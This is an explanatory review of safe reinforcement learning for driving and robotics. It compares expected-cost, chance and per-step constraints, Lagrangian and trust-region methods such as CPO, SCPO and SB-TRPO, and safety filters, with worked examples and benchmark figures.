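# Safety at every step in reinforcement learning: guarantees, benchmarks, and the requirements of driving, healthcare and robotics

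## What "safe at every step" means in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. At each time step, the system observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number measuring how well the task is going. For a car, the state might include its speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the next obstacle. The actions are accelerating, braking and steering, and the reward might be the distance covered. The system chooses an action in each state using a rule called a *policy*, which is usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over a whole run.

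The standard mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. Since chance affects every step, one policy can produce many different runs, so the quantity to maximise is the expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], which is an average over those runs. The discount factor γ, usually slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

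That objective does not forbid a crash. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that earns a high reward by driving fast and so becomes more likely to hit someone. A designer could subtract points for each collision, but would then have to decide how many kilometres of progress a collision is worth. Most work on safe reinforcement learning therefore tracks safety separately from reward. Each step has a *cost*, a number that records an unsafe event, such as 1 if the car touches something and 0 if it does not. Researchers disagree about what constraint to place on the cost.

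### Limits on the total and limits on each step

The commonest demand is a limit on the average. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function and a cost limit d to the model, and accepts a policy only if

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that meet the constraint. For some purposes, it makes sense to limit the total over a run. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) mentions resource allocation. With a fuel budget, for example, only the total amount used matters, so the fuel can be used at any point in the run.

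A limit on the expected total does not rule out serious collisions. Suppose the limit is d = 1, each step of contact counts as one unit, and there is no discounting. One policy brushes a wall for one step in every run. Another avoids contact in 99 runs out of 100 and grinds along the wall for 100 steps in the remaining one. Both have an expected total of 1, so both pass. Lowering d makes failures rarer but does not exclude them, which is why *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that CMDPs can permit rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) raises a further objection, to discounting, and the arithmetic supports it. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 500 counts for only 0.0066 of a crash at the start, so a policy that crashes at step 500 in every run would satisfy a limit of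 d = 0.01.

A per-step constraint, also called a state-wise constraint, removes both the sum and the average. In the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, every transition in every run must satisfy

C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ≤ w,

where C is the cost function and w the largest cost allowed at one step. Their example is a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. A thousand correct releases earn no credit towards a wrong one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard limits of this kind for cases where a single violation is catastrophic, such as a collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power grid. It recommends softer ones for exploration in simulation and for lapses from which the system can recover, such as a slight excess of speed.

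The CMDP constraint and the per-step constraint differ in whether cost accumulates over time and in whether the limit holds on average or in every run. The second difference matters more. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations and shows how to turn a limit on the total cost of every run into a per-step limit, by tracking the remaining budget and requiring that no step's cost exceed it. But dividing a limit on average cost among the steps still gives limits that hold only on average.

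### Chance constraints

Chance constraints allow violations but limit their probability. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks them as the middle of three safety levels, above expected-cost limits and below hard constraints, and notes that a chance constraint with a required probability of 1 is a hard constraint. There are two versions, and confusing them is a serious mistake. A *stagewise* chance constraint requires each step, taken alone, to be safe with a given probability. A *joint* chance constraint, in the terminology of *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026), requires the whole path to be safe with a given probability.

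| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total (CMDP) | E[total cost] ≤ d | Single runs far above d |
| Stagewise chance | P(step t is safe) ≥ 1 − δ, for each t | A violation in almost every run, if runs are long |
| Joint chance | P(all steps are safe) ≥ 1 − δ | Violations in a share δ of runs, however many in each |
| Per-step | Cost ≤ w at every step of every run | No violation, as long as the model is right |

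Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend one training method to cover both expected totals and joint chance constraints, and use it to train controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone. They stress that the two constraints are not equivalent, though one can imply the other. The chance of at least one violation is never larger than the expected number of violations, so a policy that averages at most 0.01 violations per run has violations in at most 1% of runs. But a low chance of violation does not guarantee a low expected number. The wall-grinding policy has violations in 1% of runs but averages one per run.

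Cordiano and colleagues close this gap by counting only the first violation in a run. The expected total then equals the probability of any violation, and the joint chance constraint becomes an ordinary CMDP with a slightly larger state that records whether a violation has already occurred. If the first crash ends the run anyway, the two quantities are equal without this change. A CMDP with a budget of zero permits no violations, and Oh and colleagues describe their own hard constraint as a limiting case of this kind. The rival definitions are therefore formally closer than the arguments between their supporters suggest. Much of the dispute is about how small the bound must be and what would count as showing that a system respects it.

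Optimising under a joint chance constraint can also favour failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, point out that the usual method minimises the task's running cost over all runs, both safe and unsafe. If the constraint allows 1% of runs to fail, and failed runs have a low running cost, the optimal policy fails in the full 1%. For example, a quadcopter that crashes uses no more battery. They propose counting the task's cost only in the runs that stay safe.

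In a guarantee that holds "with high probability", the probability may refer to the randomness of learning rather than to individual runs. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with probability at least 1 − 2δ over the randomness of learning, every policy that the method selects for execution meets a limit on its expected total cost. A single run of such a policy may still exceed the limit.

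### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

Reinforcement learning systems make many of their errors during training, so it matters whether these constraints apply throughout training or only to the final policy. Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods whose final policy is safe from methods in which every intermediate policy π₁, π₂, …, πₙ is safe as well. A safe final policy is enough when the system trains in a simulator. It is also enough when the system learns from a fixed set of recorded data, since, as Wachi and colleagues observe, such a system does not interact with the real environment until training ends. A robot that trains on a factory floor needs every intermediate policy to be safe too.

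The stronger promise, safety from the first step, depends on knowledge that the designer supplies in advance. A learner that starts with no information about what its actions do has to experience some violations before it can avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) makes this point against methods that work without a model of the environment. Zhao and colleagues describe two ways to supply the knowledge. The designer can define a set of policies known to be safe and push the learner back whenever it leaves that set, which takes a great deal of knowledge. Or the designer can supply one safe policy and let the learner widen its range only as evidence comes in, which takes less knowledge but makes exploration more cautious.

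### Why a check on each step must look ahead

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/10 = 40 m. A stationary obstacle stands 41 m ahead. If the car brakes now, it stops 1 m short of the obstacle. If it holds its speed for one more 0.1 s step, it covers 2 m and has only 39 m left in which to stop. The cost at this step is still zero, and a test that checks only for a current collision passes. The test keeps passing through more than three seconds of full braking, until the car hits the obstacle at about 3.2 m/s, some 34 steps after the action that caused the violation.

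Thomas and colleagues give a similar example, with a pedestrian in the road, and call a state *irrecoverable* if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. They also observe that a car only needs to look ahead as far as the time it takes to stop, four seconds in this example, because any unavoidable collision would happen within that time. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines an *inevitable collision state* over flight paths of unlimited length.

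Tests of driving systems also contain states of this kind. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether learned driving models react to hazards inserted into a car's path. With a look-ahead of half a second, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples from one of its two datasets and 28% from the other. These figures ignore swerving, but if a model can only brake, its last action is not to blame for a crash in such a sample.

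A penalty can teach a learner to avoid actions that lead to a violation many steps later, if it is large enough to outweigh any reward collected before the violation. Thomas and colleagues calculate that if a violation follows at most H steps after the system enters an irrecoverable state, the penalty, charged at every step after the violation, must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards available at one step, and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 is enough for a delay of 40 steps, but a delay of 500 steps requires a penalty of more than 151. The result applies to the best possible policy in a known, deterministic environment, so it does not guarantee that a partly trained network will be safe.

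The alternative is to build the look-ahead into the definition of a permitted state. A set of states is *control-invariant* if, from each state in it, some available action keeps the system inside the set. When chance plays a part, Oh and colleagues require every possible outcome of that action, not just the likely one, to lie inside the set. For the car, the set contains every combination of speed v and remaining distance x for which v²/10 ≤ x, meaning that the car can stop within the road that remains. The starting state belongs to this set because the car needs 40 m to stop and has 41 m. Holding speed for a tenth of a second takes the car outside the set, since it still needs 40 m but has only 39 m left. Braking for the same time slows it to 19.5 m/s with 39.025 m left, of which it needs 38.025 m, so it still has a metre to spare. The set is control-invariant because braking always preserves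 the margin.

Within such a set, checking a single step is enough to ensure safety over any number of steps. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) argue this by induction in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The system starts in a safe state where a verified action is available. Each verified action leads only to safe states where another is available, so the system always has a verified action to take.

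Designers want the largest control-invariant set they can compute, because a system confined to a small one can do little. The state of a parked car is such a set by itself, but a car confined to it can never drive. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) constructs its set from a backup policy. The set contains every state from which that policy reaches a small region already known to be safe, within a fixed time and without a violation. If the backup policy is full braking and the safe region is standstill, this gives exactly the car's set above, up to the speeds from which the car can stop in the time allowed.

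Second, the guarantee depends on the model being accurate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, and the safe set computed for 5 m/s² contains states from which a collision is certain. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require a model that covers everything relevant the real system can do. Other road users make this requirement hard to meet, because nothing a car does can rule out being hit from behind. Krasowski and colleagues report that, in practice, researchers often settle for a weaker property that excludes unavoidable violations caused by others.

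### How small risks add up

If the model includes disturbances without a firm bound, or the designer must estimate the risk from data, it may be impossible to reduce the chance of a violation to zero. The designer must then decide how small a chance per step is acceptable. If each step has a chance p of a violation, independent of the other steps, the chance of at least one violation in N steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.0001, or 99.99% safety per step, this is about 9.5% over 1,000 steps. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour, which raises the chance to about 97%. To keep the risk over the hour to 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 0.00000028.

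Real steps are rarely independent, because hazards come in clusters. A foggy stretch of road, for example, endangers a hundred steps in a row. Boole's inequality holds even when steps are dependent, and it states that the chance of at least one of several events occurring is at most the sum of their separate chances. A designer can therefore keep the joint risk over N steps within a limit δ by allowing each step a risk of at most δ/N. This guarantee is sound, but the limit on each step is often far stricter than necessary, because adding the risks treats a cluster of a hundred dangerous steps as a hundred separate dangers.

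Goodall and Belardinelli combine this budgeting with the look-ahead. Their method permits an action at step t only if the chance of *ever* reaching an unsafe state afterwards, with a backup policy in control, is below an allowance εₜ. The allowances must sum to no more than ε, the risk accepted for the whole run. They can be ε/T each for a run of T steps, or a shrinking series for a run with no fixed end. A series that starts at ε/2 and halves at each step falls below a millionth of ε by the twentieth step.

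The problem is clearest in runs that never end, because any constant risk per step, however small, eventually makes a violation certain if the steps are independent. Cordiano and colleagues show that a joint constraint over an infinite run is feasible only if the chance of a first violation at step t shrinks towards zero fast enough as t grows. That can happen in a system that settles towards a target while its disturbances die away, but the disturbances in traffic do not die away. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022), on planning under uncertainty, starts from the same arithmetic and treats the growing difficulty of the joint constraint as a defect. It instead places a fixed threshold on each factor in the product of probabilities. This makes planning over long horizons easier, but only because the guarantee is weaker, giving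 the passenger a minimum level of safety for each step but not for the whole journey.

### Four positions

*Safe Score Matching* (2026) argues for a hard limit at every step, but reports that most designers of online learning methods ask for a limit on the expected total cost. Control theorists such as Matthias Althoff's group in Munich and Jaime Fernández Fisac's at Princeton want a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it could lead to an unsafe state. They want a proof that no violation occurs while the model holds, as do researchers in formal methods who follow *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) and want the same kind of filter. Felix Berkenkamp, Andreas Krause and others who learn the safe limits from data start with a small region known to be safe, extend it as measurements come in, and promise safety with a stated high probability. Safety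 engineers ask for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

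## Limiting the expected total cost

A designer who limits the expected total cost accepts that some runs will exceed the limit, but can train a large neural network by trial and error without a model of the environment. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) argued that the field should adopt constraints, usually in a CMDP, as its standard way of stating safety requirements.

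### Why a constraint and not a penalty

Ray and colleagues hold that "safety specifications should be separate from task performance specifications". Safety engineers already work this way, identifying hazards (circumstances that can lead to harm) and keeping the system away from them whatever its task. Such a requirement also has a natural stopping point, since extra distance adds nothing useful once a robot keeps a safe distance from people. The cost limit marks that point, whereas a fixed penalty keeps rewarding lower cost at the expense of task performance.

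A penalty is also hard to choose, because no calculation before training shows which value will produce the desired level of safety. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot incurred very high costs. With a coefficient of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. If a workable value exists, it probably lies between the two, and the designer can find it only by training the robot repeatedly. Even a well-chosen penalty limits costs only for the policy at the end of training, not for the earlier policies.

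The last argument for limiting the expected total cost is that it can be done in large problems. When a CMDP has few states and a known model, linear programming finds the best policy exactly, but this doesn't work for a walking robot. The simulated humanoid that Achiam and colleagues used has a state of 102 numbers, and they trained its policy, a network with thousands of parameters, from sampled runs alone.

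Critics reply that somebody still has to write the cost function. If a designer forgets to count some kind of harm, the system can satisfy the constraint and still cause that harm, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want from one function to another. Ray and colleagues answer that designers can learn cost functions from human judgements, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjecture that cost functions transfer better between tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is of little use for the next.

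These are good arguments for constraints, but they do not favour a limit on the *expected total* over other constraints. A per-step constraint separates safety from the task just as cleanly and also spares the designer from choosing a penalty. Ray and colleagues themselves mention chance constraints and separate constraints for each state as possible extensions. The reason to choose the expected total is convenience. It has the same mathematical form as the expected reward, so existing training methods can estimate and reduce it.

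### Lagrangian methods

The simplest of these methods keeps the penalty but adjusts it during training. Let J_r be a policy's expected total reward, J_c its expected total cost and d the cost limit. The *Lagrangian* combines them into one objective,

L = J_r − λ(J_c − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where the multiplier λ is the current price of a unit of cost. Training changes the policy so as to raise L, and changes λ so as to lower it.

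In each round, the learner runs its current policy several times and averages the total cost. It then updates the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)),

where α is a small learning rate, and finally adjusts the policy to earn more reward net of the priced cost. Suppose the limit is 25 and α is 0.01. A policy that averages a cost of 65 raises λ from 0 to 0.4. If the next policy averages 45, λ goes up again, to 0.6, because the cost is still above the limit even though it is falling. When the average drops to 15, λ falls to 0.5 and the learner can afford slightly more risk. If the process settles, it does so at a price that holds the cost at the limit, or at zero if the best policy for the task is already safe enough. The designer never has to guess the penalty.

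The multiplier, however, rises only after the cost has exceeded the limit, so nothing ensures that the policies during training satisfy the constraint, even if the final one does. In the circle task, the four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Its cost then rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up. Achiam and colleagues also tried starting the multiplier at 1,000 for a simpler robot, which kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the reward. A high starting value does not solve the problem in general, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the robot discovers a new and dangerous skill.

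Lagrangian methods limit the final policy's cost fairly well, but they can greatly reduce its reward. Ray and colleagues tested them on Safety Gym, a set of 18 simulated navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They added a Lagrange multiplier to two standard training methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), and compared the results with unconstrained PPO. The Lagrangian versions cut the average cost in excess of the limit to 2.6% and 1.8% of unconstrained PPO's, while their rewards fell to 24% and 33%. On the hardest tasks, in which a four-legged robot has to learn to walk as well as to avoid obstacles, the rewards fell to 0% and 5%, meaning the robot did almost nothing useful.

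### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training, not only the last one, to stay within the cost limit. A new policy's cost is unknown until the policy runs, so their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts it from data already collected with the current policy.

The prediction uses the *cost advantage* A_C(s, a). This is the extra cost to be expected from taking action a in state s and then returning to the current policy, compared with following the current policy throughout. CPO averages the advantage over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would choose there. It requires

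J_C(πₖ) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d,

where πₖ is the current policy and γ the discount factor. The left-hand side is a good estimate only if the new policy visits much the same states as the old one. CPO therefore considers only policies close to the current one, within a *trust region*. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The average KL divergence over the visited states must not exceed a small number δ.

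Within the trust region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward that meets the estimated cost constraint. Solving this exactly for a neural network would take too much computation, so CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the KL divergence. It then shortens the resulting step until the cost estimated from sampled data meets the constraint. It calculates a new multiplier at every step, which avoids the delay of gradually adjusting an old one.

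Because of these approximations, a step can still put the policy over the limit. If no policy in the trust region appears to satisfy the constraint, CPO takes a *recovery step*, which lowers the cost as fast as the trust region allows and ignores the reward.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how badly one exact update can go wrong, provided the current policy is among those the update may choose from:

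J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest magnitude, across all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the second term is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The bound therefore permits an excess about 14 times the largest possible total.

Setting ε = 1 is pessimistic, because ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. But the trust region does not guarantee a small ε, because it limits the average change over states, while ε depends on the worst state. Even an ε of 0.01 would allow an excess of 14. To bring the excess down to 1 with ε = 1, the designer would have to set δ to about five billionths, two million times smaller than before, and training would make almost no progress. Achiam and colleagues say that the version of their update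 with the full guarantee takes steps too small to be practical. The possible excess is so large because it grows with the square of the horizon, which is about 100 steps for a discount of 0.99.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), a later extension of the method, gives a bound with the same weakness. The paper also notes that neither bound accounts for the error from estimating costs and advantages from a limited number of runs. So the theorem explains why small steps are sensible, but it gives no useful assurance about any particular policy.

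CPO has to be judged by its experimental results, which are mixed. In the original experiments, it held the cost almost exactly at the limit in the simpler tasks, while a Lagrangian method overshot and undershot. Achiam and colleagues had created a margin of safety by adding to the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Two years later, Ray and colleagues, with Achiam again among them, left that estimate out and got the opposite result on Safety Gym. CPO kept 78% of the yardstick's reward, but its excess cost was 59% of the yardstick's, against about 2% for the Lagrangian methods, which lack CPO's theorem about each update. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder.

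### Rare catastrophes

The main objection to the CMDP approach is that a limit on an average permits rare catastrophes, and it would apply even to a method that kept every policy exactly within the limit.

Ray and colleagues mention one remedy, the *conditional value at risk*, which is the expected cost over a chosen fraction of the worst outcomes. The wall-grinding policy and the policy that brushes the wall in every run have equal expected total costs, but over the worst 1% of runs the first averages 100 and the second averages 1. A limit on the conditional value at risk can therefore exclude the grinding policy.

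Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead replace the total cost of a run with its largest single cost. The training methods described so far work with sums, so the largest cost has to be written as a sum. The learner carries a record M of the highest cost so far in the run and charges itself only for increases in it:

Dₜ = max(Cₜ − Mₜ, 0).

If the costs over five steps are 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, the charges are 0, 0.2, 0, 0.3 and 0. They add up to 0.5, the largest cost in the run. The expected sum of the charges must not exceed w, the largest cost allowed at one step.

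When the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, only the first violation in a run adds to the total, so the method limits the same quantity as a joint chance constraint. The guarantee is weaker with graded costs. One run in a hundred can reach a cost of 1 while the expected maximum stays at 0.01.

The training procedure, SCPO, follows CPO but adds an explicit margin of 2(H + 1)ε√(δ/2) to the estimated cost, where H is the number of steps in a run and ε now refers to the charges. If the learner could solve each update exactly, every new policy would meet the constraint in expectation. The margin can be large. For runs of 1,000 steps and δ = 0.01, it is about 142ε, which exceeds 1 if ε is above about 0.007. On one navigation task, Zhao and colleagues measured a gap of only about 0.001 between the bound and the true value, which implies a tiny ε, at least as estimated from samples. Early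 in training, approximation errors made the bound and the true value overlap.

Zhao and colleagues compared SCPO with eight other methods, including CPO and several Lagrangian ones, on simulated robots ranging from a point mass to a humanoid. All the safe learning methods had a cost limit of zero. Only SCPO brought costs close to zero on most tasks. On the humanoid it had the lowest cost per step, but some other methods had a lower total cost per run because SCPO's robot took longer detours around the hazards. They state that their guarantee holds only in expectation and that violations remain possible in use.

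Much of the same team tried to close that gap a year later. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the spread of the largest cost as well as its mean. If μ is the mean and σ² the variance over runs, their constraint is

μ + kσ² ≤ w,

where the designer chooses k. A larger k penalises policies that are usually safe but occasionally very unsafe. The largest cost then stays within w in at least a share 1 − 1/(k²ψ + 1) of runs, where ψ is the smallest variance that any policy has.

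With k = 100, the guaranteed share is 99% if ψ = 0.01 but only 50% if ψ = 0.0001. The designer of a system without a model does not know ψ in advance, and so cannot tell what share a given k guarantees. The constraint still helps, since it gives rare bad runs more weight than the mean does. Zhao and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier methods on simulated locomotion tasks. But the word "absolute" in the title overstates the result, which is a high-probability guarantee and again requires the learner to estimate the mean and the variance from samples.

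Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, respond differently, by dropping the budget. They accept that a cumulative limit suits fuel or total exposure to something harmful, but argue that it does not suit the force on a walker's joint, because gentle steps do not make up for a damaging one. In their method, each violation reduces the probability that the run "survives", for instance by multiplying it by e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ is a severity setting. Later rewards are weighted by this probability, so they count for less after a violation. The constraint is a minimum probability of survival up to a random time.

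The two wall policies rank very differently by survival probability than by expected total cost. With λ = 1 and no discounting, the survival probability is 37% for the policy that brushes the wall once in every run and 99% for the policy that grinds along it in one run out of a hundred. Survival probability depends mostly on how many runs contain a violation, and very little on how much cost those runs accumulate. Milosevic and colleagues prove that it can stay fixed while the cumulative cost grows without limit. Their method matched the realism of a specialised reference method in training a simulated human with 90 muscles to walk, and reached its best result after 21 million steps instead of 90 million. They claim no hard guarantee for individual actions.

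### Aiming at zero cost

If no violation is acceptable, the direct approach is to set the cost limit to zero. This removes the formal objection about rare catastrophes but leaves open whether a learner can reach a zero-cost policy and still do its task.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, explain why the standard methods struggle when the cost limit is zero. A Lagrangian multiplier rises when the cost exceeds the limit and falls when the cost is below it. Since the cost is never below zero, the multiplier can never fall. If it starts low, the policy may remain unsafe for a long time, and if it starts high, the learner becomes too cautious and stays that way.

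A decision problem with two states shows another reason CPO fails. From the first state, action *a* leads to a second state, where the learner collects a reward. In the second state, action *a* may cause a violation and action *b* is safe. The best policy is to take *a* and then *b*, which earns the full reward at no cost. A new learner chooses at random in both states, so it sometimes causes a violation, and CPO begins with recovery steps.

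The chance of a violation is proportional to the probability of entering the second state times the probability of choosing the wrong action there. A recovery step has to reduce this product as fast as possible, so it never makes the second state more likely. CPO also never stops recovering, because the limit on KL divergence keeps the probability of the wrong action above zero, and entering the second state therefore always carries some risk. The learner becomes safe by avoiding the state where it could have learned to act safely, so if it starts by going there half the time, it can never earn more than half of the available reward.

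SB-TRPO (Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation) requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. If the current policy costs 20 and the best nearby policy costs 16, then β = 0.75 requires a cost of at most 17. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the method picks the one with the highest reward. In the two-state problem, the learner can go to the second state more often as long as it also gets better at choosing *b*. With β = 1, the method reduces to CPO.

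For problems with finitely many states and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the best value possible at that cost. The practical version computes one step that would most improve the reward and another that would most reduce the cost, then combines them so that the cost falls by just the required amount. The convergence proof does not cover this version, and it concerns only the policy that training eventually produces. Wagner and colleagues assume that training happens in a simulator or another setting where violations do no harm.

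They tested SB-TRPO against ten other methods on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of zero. Each method trained for 20 million steps from each of five random starting points, and β was 0.75 throughout. They report the share of episodes without a violation and the "safe reward", which is the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. In Point Goal, a simple robot drives to a series of targets while avoiding hazards and fragile objects. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns reward for circling near a boundary it must not cross.

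| Method | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Point Goal: safe reward | Car Circle: episodes without violation | Car Circle: safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% | 1.6 | 99% | 7.5 |
| CPO | 86% | −1.3 | 99% | 0.96 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 79% | 0.09 | 81% | 11 |
| PPO with multiplier | 47% | 1.3 | 86% | 7.5 |

CPO had fewer violations than SB-TRPO on Point Goal, but its reward was negative, which in this task means the robot tended to move away from its targets. Videos of a similar task show CPO's robot avoiding the area where the targets and hazards are, as one would expect from the two-state example. CPO's updates on Car Circle fit the same explanation. Most were at right angles to the direction that would have increased the reward, or pointed away from it, which suggests CPO spent much of its training in recovery.

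SB-TRPO therefore achieves a better balance. It comes close to the goal on Car Circle and the two speed-limit tasks, where 98% to 100% of episodes are free of violations, but not on the other four tasks. On Point Goal, 32% of episodes contained a violation. The average cost was about 56 in those episodes and 18 over all episodes, so the policy would satisfy the constraint of a CMDP with Safety Gym's usual cost limit of 25.

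That last comparison supports Wagner and colleagues' argument against positive limits, which is that learners use up whatever allowance they get. When the team raised CPO's cost limit from 0 to 15 on a swimming task with a speed limit, the share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%.

SB-TRPO also has a trade-off setting, β. Varying it between 0.6 and 0.9 moved the results along a nearly straight line from more reward to more safety. Changing how the learner estimates advantages, with β still at 0.75, raised the safe reward on Point Goal from 1.6 to 5.0 and lowered the share of violation-free episodes from 68% to 51%. One value of β worked reasonably well on all seven tasks, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. But the designer still cannot tell from β how safe the finished policy will be, which was the original complaint against penalties. The comparison also leaves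 out both methods that constrain the largest cost in a run, so it does not show which reply to the objection works best.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to problems that all these methods share. In the navigation tasks, the cost is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 when it narrowly misses, so the learner gets no warning that a hazard is close. The learner also has only noisy estimates of the direction of each update, based on a limited number of runs. Wagner and colleagues recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate while the trained system is in use.

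## Checking every action before it is carried out

A safety filter checks each action the policy chooses, and the machine carries out only those that pass. If the check is sound, the machine never carries out an unsafe action, however badly training has gone.

### The case for a hard guarantee

Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from Althoff's group, that penalties and limits on expected cost give no assurance in situations the system did not meet in training. Krasowski also expects a filter to improve performance by letting the learner practise on the real machine. Without one, a learner that tries random actions cannot be guaranteed safe, so most training for cars and robots takes place in simulators, which never match the real world completely.

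Fisac's group at Princeton is more concerned with rare events. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, observe that a chance constraint permits catastrophes even when every modelling assumption holds. They accept this for a robot vacuum cleaner but not for a car. Many dangerous events on the road are rare because they are extreme, so a system can fail every time a particular unusual situation arises and still count as "statistically safe". A worst-case check gives that situation the same weight as any other.

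*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which introduced shields, presents the separation of safety from learning as an advantage. A learning algorithm may be too complicated to analyse while the safety rule is simple, and a filter's guarantee does not depend on how the algorithm works or how fast it converges. Hsu and colleagues describe the ideal case, a filter that rejects only actions that would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. The best policy behind that filter performs as well as the best safe policy, so one team can design the filter without knowing the task and another can train the policy without considering safety. For most robots, nobody can compute such a filter, and the filters used in practice also reject some safe actions.

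A filter has to deal only with the present state. Verifying the finished policy could replace the filter, but Krasowski explains that for a car this would mean working out every traffic situation that could occur, checking the policy in all of them, and repeating this after each update.

### The safety function and the induction proof

Krasowski and colleagues describe the check as a *safety function* φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the filter has verified action a as safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The function may equal 0 for a safe action, but it must never equal 1 for an unsafe one.

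To evaluate φ, the filter computes a set R(s, a) that contains every state that could follow the action. Let A(s) be the set of verified actions in state s. The filter accepts a only if every state s′ in R(s, a) meets two conditions:

s′ satisfies the safety specification, and A(s′) is not empty.

The definition uses verified actions to define verified actions, but a control-invariant set avoids this apparent circularity. The filter can accept any action for which R(s, a) lies inside the set, or it can plan a sequence of actions that ends in such a set.

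If sₜ is safe and A(sₜ) is not empty, the filter lets through some action from A(sₜ). By the definition of φ, the next state sₜ₊₁ is then also safe and A(sₜ₊₁) is not empty. By induction, a system that starts in such a state stays safe at every later step.

The proof does not depend on the policy, so the guarantee covers an untrained network as well as a trained one. But it does depend on three premises that can fail in practice: the starting state has a verified action, the filter finds such an action before the time step ends, and R contains whatever the real system does next.

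Hsu and colleagues show that every provably correct filter relies, explicitly or implicitly, on a fallback controller that could keep the system safe from its current state onwards. The filter keeps this controller available but may never use it. For example, a filter could let a car drive all day without an emergency stop, as long as one would work at any moment.

### Replacing, projecting and masking actions

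Suppose the braking car can safely slow down at any rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s², but its policy proposes to hold its speed. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways to intervene. *Replacement* substitutes a safe action chosen regardless of the proposal, such as full braking or a random rate from the safe range. *Projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposal, here braking at 2.5 m/s². *Masking* restricts the policy to the safe range before it chooses.

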